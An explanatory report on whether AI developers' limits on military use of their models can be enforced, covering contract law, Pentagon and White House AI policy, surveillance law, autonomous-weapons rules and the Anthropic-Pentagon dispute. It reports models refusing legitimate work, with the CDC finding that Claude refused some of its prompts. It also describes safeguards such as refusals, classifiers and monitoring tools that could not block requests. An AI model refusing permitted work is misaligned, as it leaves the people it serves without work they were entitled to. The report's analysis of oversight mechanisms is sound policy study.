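# Whether AI Developers' Safeguards for Military Use Can Be Enforced

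## What developers promise, and what makes a promise enforceable

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models supply them to armed forces under certain conditions. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code, sift intelligence reports and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Developers commonly say that their models will not be used for mass surveillance of their own country's people or to direct weapons that kill without human control. People in the industry call such limits red lines, meaning uses that the developer will not permit whatever the customer wants. Whether a military customer has to respect a red line depends largely on the wording of the contract and on engineering, and developers' announcements usually describe both only in part.

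On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) moved to shut Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, out of defence work after the company insisted on both red lines. Hours later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents both red lines as part of that deal. The Associated Press reported in The Republic that it was unclear why the Pentagon had agreed to one company's limits and not the other's.

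Perhaps the two companies were asking for different things under the same name, or perhaps the Pentagon objected less to the limit than to who would enforce it. Either way, the headline wording of a red line matters less than what would happen if the military decided to cross it. A safeguard is substantive if it would change what the military can do with a model when the military wants to do it, and presentational if it restates existing law or intentions and would not stop anything the military chose to do.

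### The kinds of safeguard

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: the model's training, software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that customers accept. Military deals add a few more, and the layers differ most in when they act.

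Safety training comes first, before anyone uses the model. The developer adjusts the model so that it tends to follow certain values and decline certain tasks. When a customer later requests one of those tasks, the model may refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help rank targets for drone strikes, replied that it could not "provide a prioritization scheme".

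Refusals have the advantage of working even on a network that the developer cannot monitor. But a model has only the request to go on, and an instruction to find patterns in a set of phone records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign agents or to American protesters. Models also refuse legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

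A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers. Some classifiers can block a request or answer while the system is in use. Others can only flag it, which makes a difference only if someone with the authority to act later reads the flags. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it runs classifiers on a military system even if they only record requests and cannot stop them.

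Control of where the model runs acts earlier than any of these, because it can rule out a use altogether. In a cloud-only deployment, the model runs in data centres and users reach it over a network, while in an edge deployment it runs on the device itself, which might be a drone. A weapon that has to work after losing its connection cannot depend on a model in a data centre. Cloud deployment also lets whoever operates the servers update a classifier or cut off access during use, but that operator may not be the developer. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the Claude models it built for national security customers ran on infrastructure from Amazon Web Services. Developers have the least control over open-weight models, because they hand over the trained parameters. The holder can then run and alter the model without the developer, who has no way to apply later safeguards to it.

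Some agreements place company staff alongside the users. OpenAI promises to have engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". They might notice a forbidden use as it happens or learn of it soon after, but engineers whose job is to help the customer have no veto unless the contract gives them one. Their security clearances also impose duties of secrecy that may keep them from telling the company's management what happened.

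The remaining safeguards are written rules. A usage policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses, and it binds a customer only if the contract includes it. Contract terms can state the same limits directly. A customer who has signed these rules may decide against a forbidden use, and the rules give the developer grounds to complain afterward, but they have no effect while the use is happening.

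A usage policy is also weak because the developer can rewrite it. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and named both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new policy still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer banned military use in general. A company spokesperson said OpenAI wanted a set of clear, universal principles, and also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, objected that the new text substituted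 legality for safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that by that October the company was seeking out military uses it had forbidden a year before. Google withdrew a comparable pledge in 2025, and no customer had to break or bargain away either company's promise.

### What a government contract gives the supplier

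The Pentagon's direct contracts with the leading developers date from the summer of 2025. On 14 July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The sums committed can be far smaller. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists Anthropic's award at just under $2 million, alongside the Pentagon notice that values it at $200 million. The announcement included the phrase "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out chains of tasks, but Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

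A year later, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 more pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that go well beyond a sale of software. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or help commanders make decisions. They could receive briefings on military operations and plans, and in return they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their future models and join simulated crises. The papers list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the models would improve. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told the outlet that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. On its own, it is a weak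 reason for suspicion, because the phrase covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets, and a company can help build some autonomous systems while refusing to build others.

For enforcement, the legal form of these awards matters more than their subject. Anthropic called its award a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement". Federal agencies ordinarily buy things through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a standard way of settling disputes. An other transaction agreement is a contract outside that regulation. Congress allows such agreements because the ordinary requirements, especially those on intellectual property, had discouraged many companies from working with the government (Toomey and Di Vito, *Government Contracts*, 2024). The Pentagon can use them for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful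 prototype. A prototype agreement worth up to $100 million needs no special approval. Between $100 million and $500 million, a senior procurement official must state in writing that the arrangement is essential to the project's success. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, the production deal can follow without a new competition.

These agreements used to be an exception. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a March 2025 memorandum made them, along with a streamlined kind of solicitation, a default route for software that the Pentagon buys through its dedicated software pathway.

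Ordinary procurement is more favorable to a developer's restrictions than the disputes of 2026 suggested. When an agency buys a commercial product, it generally does so on commercial terms, starting from the seller's acceptable use policy. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, says in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that suppliers restrict the government's use of their products all the time. An agency that wants broader rights can ask for them, and may have to pay. When an agency orders through a master agreement that another part of government negotiated, it mostly inherits the restrictions in that agreement. An other transaction agreement has no default restrictions, only those the two sides write into it.

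A contractual restriction can be hard to enforce against the government, which has powers that a private customer lacks. It can end a contract because it no longer wants the work, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong (termination for convenience), and it can direct changes while the contract runs. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that if the two sides disagree over what the contract allows, the supplier must typically keep performing and seek relief later under the Contract Disputes Act. This rule is meant to prevent disputes over terms from halting public business. The supplier's claim goes first to the contracting officer, who works for the government. The Air Force's disputes rules, *Subpart 5333.2*, require that officer to consult the agency's lawyers before issuing a final decision, and only then can the supplier appeal to a board or a court. A developer's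 objection to a use therefore does not suspend it, and the government can keep using the model while the claim is resolved, which can take months or years.

A supplier that wins a contract claim against the federal government usually gets money, because federal law allows such claims chiefly for payment. A tribunal that finds a breach calculates the supplier's loss and seldom orders the agency to stop doing something. That remedy works for unpaid invoices but is poorly suited to enforcing a red line, such as a ban on surveillance. The people harmed by a forbidden surveillance programme are not parties to the contract, and the developer, which was paid either way, may have no loss that a tribunal can measure in money.

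Most of these rules do not apply to other transaction agreements. Tillipman reads the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) to mean that the Contract Disputes Act does not cover them. The parties may copy the Act's procedures into their agreement but do not have to, and they have only the termination rights and remedies they negotiate. This could help a developer as easily as hurt it. A company that the Pentagon badly wanted could insist on a right to suspend service the day it discovered a forbidden use, which is more than a supplier can normally expect under the ordinary rules. But a company in a hurry could sign an agreement that states principles and provides no remedy for breach. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of agreement a developer has signed without seeing the text.

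Developers often supply the military through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into the system the military uses. Anthropic named Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software, as the partner through which Claude had entered workflows on classified networks. The Pentagon has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate commercial agreement with the developer. A restriction in the developer's agreement applies to the military only if the integrator has included it in the Pentagon contract. If a military user breaks the restriction, the developer's complaint may be against the integrator, even though the integrator only sold the system.

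OpenAI's old ban on military use shows how easily a restriction can get lost this way. In 2023, while the ban still stood, the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to unnamed sources in a WIRED report that Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises. Microsoft confirmed that it had opened the service to the US government that year and that its own terms applied. If the report is right, nobody had to breach anything, because the contract that governed the use was Microsoft's, not OpenAI's.

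### Regulation by contract

The rules on what the military may do with AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and single companies rather than from statutes or regulations. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract". Such an agreement binds only the parties that signed it, and they can amend it whenever they like. Legislators do not debate it, and the public mostly cannot read it. But Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that because the Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer, its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

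The part of Tillipman's argument most relevant to red lines is about timing. The government interprets the agreement first, and often it is the only party that does. It acts on its interpretation, and the developer contests it later, if the developer ever finds out. Tillipman argues that the power to terminate does not solve this, because it means withdrawing the technology entirely, and by then the conduct has already taken place. Even withdrawal may fail. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it running until a replacement was ready.

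Tillipman wrote this analysis in March 2026, before the contract papers were released, and parts of it rely on press reports and on the extracts that OpenAI chose to publish. Its account of procurement law does not depend on those sources and is the stronger part. Technical controls that the developer operates can prevent a use as it happens, which written terms cannot do, and Tillipman allows that these controls may be the most meaningful protection available. Their value then depends on whether the customer has a right to demand their removal.

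There is a reasonable case that developers' limits on military use should not be enforceable. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting, and about the guardrails on a state's military, are obligations of the state, and that it is worrying to see companies take them over. The Pentagon reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that it does not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Both objections concern who ought to set the limits. Whether the limits that developers advertise would hold is a separate factual question, and it matters to a public that relies on them, whoever ought to set them.

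### Six questions to ask of any safeguard

To illustrate the test, suppose a Pentagon analyst wants to use a model to build profiles of Americans from location records the government bought from a data broker. The Pentagon's lawyers consider this legal, but the developer has announced that it does not permit mass domestic surveillance.

1. **What does the term forbid that the law does not?** A term against "unlawful surveillance" leaves the analyst free to proceed, because the lawyers have already said yes. A term against profiling Americans from purchased data does not. A term that merely repeats the law can still be worth something, as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology. A developer generally could not sue over other people's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but it could call the same conduct a breach of its own agreement.

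2. **Who decides whether a use falls under it?** The developer may think that the profiles are obviously mass surveillance, and the Pentagon may think that they are foreign intelligence work with some Americans in the data. If the contract leaves the judgement to the Pentagon, even a strict term can shrink to nothing.

3. **Can the developer see the use?** On a classified network it may receive no record of what users ask. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and Amodei did not know, as The Intercept recounts. A company in that position cannot report a breach of its terms, let alone prove one.

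4. **Can it block the use?** The model might refuse the analyst, a classifier might stop the request, or the developer might switch off access. A refusal, or a classifier that blocks requests automatically, can work even if the answer to the third question is no. Switching off access in response to a forbidden use requires the developer to learn of that use first.

5. **What follows a breach?** Possible answers run from a right to suspend service at once, through termination and a claim for money, to nothing. It matters which contract contains the remedy, and whether the developer is a party to it.

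6. **Can the customer have the safeguard changed?** The Pentagon can ask for new contract terms, for a model with different training or for the removal of a classifier, and it can take its business to a competitor if the developer declines. One released document described OpenAI models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. Even on that account, the customer had treated the model's refusals as a matter for negotiation.

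## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop accepting suppliers' limits on lawful uses of AI. His six-page memo to senior leaders, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The same administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the company's award in July 2025, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

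The clause concerns what a supplier can object to under the contract. The instruction about usage policies may go further. Tillipman takes it to cover technical guardrails as well as written terms. On that reading, the Pentagon would avoid a model that refuses lawful military requests, even if the contract doesn't mention refusals. This reading is reasonable, but "usage policy" normally means the written list of forbidden uses, and Hegseth gave no separate order about classifiers or safety training.

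Hegseth explained the hurry in the rest of the memo. He wanted three million civilian and military personnel to have AI models, at every classification level, and AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). New models were to reach users within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to negotiate restrictions on each one. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend). The memo also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not in a statute.

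A contract with a bare "any lawful use" clause does badly on the six questions. It forbids nothing that the law allows, and the government is the first to judge what that is. It gives the developer no right to see how the government uses its AI, block a use or suspend service over one. A developer that blocked a lawful use anyway might itself breach the contract.

### From the memo to contract terms

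The 180 days ran out on 8 July 2026, and it is unclear whether the clause had become standard by then. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) mentions Pentagon agreements with eight leading AI companies in May. OpenAI had already accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause alongside safeguards of its own, while Anthropic had refused one. But agreements with the best-known developers are weak evidence about every contract for AI services, which would include contracts with integrators and small software firms. The Pentagon circulated template language for AI contracts on 20 October, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes it as implementing a different policy, President Trump's order that models be truthful and politically neutral.

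President Trump adopted much of Hegseth's position in June, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This is broader than Hegseth's clause because it concerns what a supplier is able to do, regardless of what its contract allows. A developer that could cut off access on its own would be a problem under this policy even if it had never done so.

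The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end their contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. This includes contracts under which those companies are only subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid the policy by selling through an integrator. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies order from, tried to extend the idea to civilian purchases. Its draft clause of March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also prohibited the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but explicitly did not require anyone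 to retrain the model. A supplier would therefore have had to remove a filter that enforced a usage policy, but could apparently have kept refusals that came from training. Another provision allowed the supplier's staff to look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. That is a sensible privacy rule, but it would also have made it harder for a developer to notice a forbidden use.

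After suppliers objected, GSA dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in its redraft of 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The redraft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. GSA then issued a final version as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing rules that takes effect before any formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes in the final text but does not mention a return of the lawful-purpose licence, so GSA has probably left it out.

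The final clause, in force since 19 October, still overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the clause no longer includes the lawful-purpose licence, though, a developer's ban on surveillance may not conflict with it and could still apply in a civilian contract. Civilian suppliers had two rounds of public comment in which to win that concession, whereas Hegseth's clause was an internal order that suppliers had to fight in private negotiations.

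### The case against a supplier's veto

The best argument for the Pentagon's position rests on accountability for the use of force. Voters elect a president, whose orders pass through civilian leaders and officers to the people who carry them out, and each is accountable to someone above. The White House memorandum calls this "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". A software company's executives are outside that chain. If they wrongly block an operation, voters can't remove them, and soldiers harmed by the mistake may have no claim against them. The executives will also often know less than the commander because they haven't seen the intelligence.

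Even a limit that sounds modest can give a company a lot of power if the company decides how it applies. Almost everyone agrees that a ship's missile defences may need to fire faster than a person can react. If a developer has banned weapons that act without human control, somebody has to decide whether those defences break the ban, and the Pentagon doesn't think it should be the developer. With several suppliers, each free to change its usage policy, the armed forces could end up working under several sets of company rules at once.

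This argument is very strong against a company that wants to approve individual strikes, but weaker against a general limit that both sides agree on before any operation begins. Companies routinely decide what to sell, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Elected officials also haven't decided everything that "lawful" covers. Where Congress has not legislated, the limits are often rules that the executive branch wrote for itself and can change.

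Commanders also need tools that work when they expect them to. A refusal during an attack is a failure whatever the reason for it, and models refuse legitimate work by mistake, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude. Losing access altogether would be worse. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system in the middle of an operation. These are objections to safeguards that act during use, such as refusals, blocking classifiers and cut-off switches, but not to a written ban, which can't interrupt an operation. However, the safeguards that act during use are also the most likely to stop a forbidden use.

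Finally, the government says it doesn't want to do what developers forbid. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, written days after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, reports that Hegseth tried to reassure the public that "all lawful use" would not extend to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum likewise bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". If the government does not intend these uses, a supplier's ban doesn't benefit the public and gives the supplier a way to interfere.

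But if the Pentagon has no wish to do these things, it should lose little by promising not to do them. It would give up the final say on borderline cases, so the dispute is again about who decides. The assurance also depends on what the law prohibits, because the clause allows any use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful.

### Ranking a city's residents

Suppose the military buys location and browsing data on everyone in an American city and asks a model to rank the residents by how likely they are to join a protest. Two Pentagon agencies have already bought similar data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data, including data from phones in the United States. In letters that Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency acknowledged buying some records of domestic internet traffic.

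The guest post in Astral Codex Ten argues that the government can do whatever it wants with data it has bought from a company, apart from certain phone location records. That claim is too broad, and its authors say they aren't lawyers. But buying the data does avoid most of the legal checks people would expect.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government generally needs a warrant from a judge to search private information. In the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people have little such protection for records they have shared with a business, such as a bank or telephone company. It limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a suspect's location history from a phone company. The Court described the decision as narrow and said it was not considering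 collection for national security.

*Carpenter* was about records that the government forced a company to hand over, whereas data brokers sell location data willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data. A court might well disagree, particularly if the data covered a whole city's movements, but until one does, the Pentagon's lawyers can use the agency's reading.

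The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) would be an even smaller obstacle. It generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The Act regulates the interception of communications and certain other kinds of surveillance, which ordinarily do not include buying a file from a broker.

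FISA does matter for intercepted messages. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 and must renew periodically, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. When those foreigners communicate with Americans, the agencies also obtain the Americans' messages, which is known as incidental collection. They can then search what they have collected, under rules that the court approves. Those rules are written for particular searches, and ranking all of a city's residents would be very hard to fit within them. So the law is stricter about what the government may do with messages it intercepted than with location records it bought, even though the location records may reveal just as much about a person's life.

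Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence work more generally, including much of the collection abroad that FISA does not cover. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only in listed categories and under procedures the attorney general has approved. One category is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual of procedures defines to include information the public can buy, so a file for sale can count as public even if the people in it don't know it exists.

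The same manual prohibits intelligence units from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. This would rule out the crudest version of the ranking. But because the ban applies only when monitoring is the sole purpose, a unit could justify the collection by saying that it wanted to protect a nearby base from unrest or look for foreign influence among the organisers. The president can also amend the executive order, and the Pentagon can revise its manual with the attorney general's approval.

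A provision of the Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a statutory prohibition. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the individual expressly authorises the record or it belongs to an authorised law enforcement activity. A list of likely protesters looks like such a record. Government lawyers might argue that a forecast doesn't describe anything a person has done, or they might rely on the law enforcement exception. Relying on that exception could create another legal problem, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law.

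Any of this would be hard to bring before a judge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people the Army had watched because of their political activity argued that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific enough harm. Residents of the city in the example would also have to find out that the ranking existed.

The military could probably buy the data legally without a warrant. The ranking would be hard to defend legally if its only purpose was to track protest, but arguably lawful if the Pentagon could point to another purpose. The Pentagon's own lawyers would decide which case applied, and no judge would have to approve the work beforehand. Once those lawyers had approved it, a developer that had agreed to "any lawful use" could not refuse on the basis of that clause.

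Until June 2026, a more specific rule prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. The rule was in guidance that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance" and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the new memorandum's ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance as a restriction that Trump's earlier directives had avoided. The ban adds very little in the city example, since the people running the project would have authorisation and a legal opinion.

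Much of this law dates from a time when the work needed to analyze large amounts of data protected people. As the guest post notes, no agency could read every message in a large database to work out who held which opinions, and a search for a dissident's name would miss anyone who avoided writing it. A language model can go through the whole database and give every person in it a score. The legal status of the bought data hasn't changed, but analysis that once required more staff than any agency had now takes little staff time.

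### How much human judgement a weapon needs

Autonomous weapons must follow the general law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. The specific American rules on autonomy are mostly in Directive 3000.09, which Rosen notes is internal Pentagon policy, not a statute.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for extensive testing. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is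 exempt. The exemptions include certain human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He added that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Breaking Defense observed that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still in that phase. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

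Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This reasoning has some merit. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act and few civilians it could mistake for targets, while a drone hunting people in a town has more time and many more civilians around it. But the Pentagon both decides what is appropriate and wants to use the weapon, so a contract that relies on this phrase gives a developer very little to enforce.

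Even the more precise definitions leave room for interpretation. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If they then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets a human selected or are now selecting their own. In other cases, the classification depends on how people operate the weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. Dropping that requirement could turn the drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

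The directive barely addresses language models that sort intelligence and propose targets, because its definitions are about weapons and these models do not fire anything. If an officer approves a long list of proposed targets at a few seconds each, a human has formally selected every one. Rosen notes that armed forces were already using AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and argues that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with the harm to civilians. A red line against fully autonomous weapons might not cover using AI to generate targets either.

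The Pentagon can amend the directive without a vote in Congress, though it must notify Congress of changes. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might offer a quicker route. Its power to waive non-statutory requirements is, as worded, broad enough to cover the directive, although the memo does not mention the directive.

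In a June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so that the AI systems it adopts would "respect the chain of command" and fit the administration's new policy. The deadline fell in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, a looser directive would also relax the developer's contractual limits as soon as it took effect. To prevent that, a developer would have to write the 2023 version into the agreement, as OpenAI says it did, and make sure that no other term allowed the Pentagon to follow the newer one.

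## Anthropic's usage policy for military customers

Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers explicitly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where they were legal. These limits therefore did not depend on how the Pentagon interpreted surveillance law or whether it kept Directive 3000.09. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and no direct way to find out whether the military was following it.

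### The safeguards on Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic built for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the safeguards on these models in its order of 27 August 2026, which decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

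The court took most of these facts from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not dispute. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control over Claude, because the government had alleged that it could disable the model during a military operation. But the government had good reason to challenge the evidence, and it backed away from the allegation instead. The account is probably accurate, though it reflects poorly on Anthropic, which had publicly emphasized its red lines.

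Claude Gov had weaker protections than the commercial version of Claude. Its monitoring tool recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the tool could not block a request or change the model's answer. If an analyst had asked for profiles of American protesters, the tool might have recorded a high score and Claude might have written the profiles anyway, without Anthropic learning about the score or the profiles.

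The model's training might have stopped some requests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, explains that the company trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that the commercial models may refuse. Claude Gov may still have refused other requests. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic restricted the two uses in its contracts and through safeguards built into the models. But the court found that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" its policy by technical means, so the model's refusals can't have been a dependable barrier.

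The remaining safeguard was the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

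Anthropic also lost control of each model once the military deployed it. The company could not see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Even if Anthropic had discovered a forbidden use and ended its agreement the same day, the model would have kept running until the Pentagon or a partner company switched it off.

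For a long time the Pentagon seemed content with the policy. While the two bans were in force, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Amodei later told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation that the restrictions had obstructed.

### The negotiation over "all lawful uses"

The disagreement began in September 2025, according to Anthropic's brief, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's memo made such a clause general policy the following January.

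Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. According to PPC Land, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic did not object to about 98 to 99 percent of uses. The figure shows how much the company had conceded, but it would not have reassured the Pentagon, which objected to suppliers setting any limits.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a hypothetical case he put to Amodei in early December, in which hypersonic missiles are heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic wanted in such cases. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on 4 December that the Pentagon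 would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. In its brief, Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any limits on operations beyond the usage policy.

Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic may have seen an offer to grant exceptions as a concession, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions. An officer facing incoming missiles would see the same offer as having to ask a software company for permission to shoot them down.

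An exemption for missile defence could have solved this problem, but Michael was not interested in one. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts his emails with Amodei, which became public during the lawsuit. In January, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic had revised its view. Amodei repeated that the two limits had to stay. On 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic proposed. He said they came from knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon about its operations. Michael called Anthropic's position "just not workable" and wrote that the Pentagon made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

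By mid-February the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic, according to a senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

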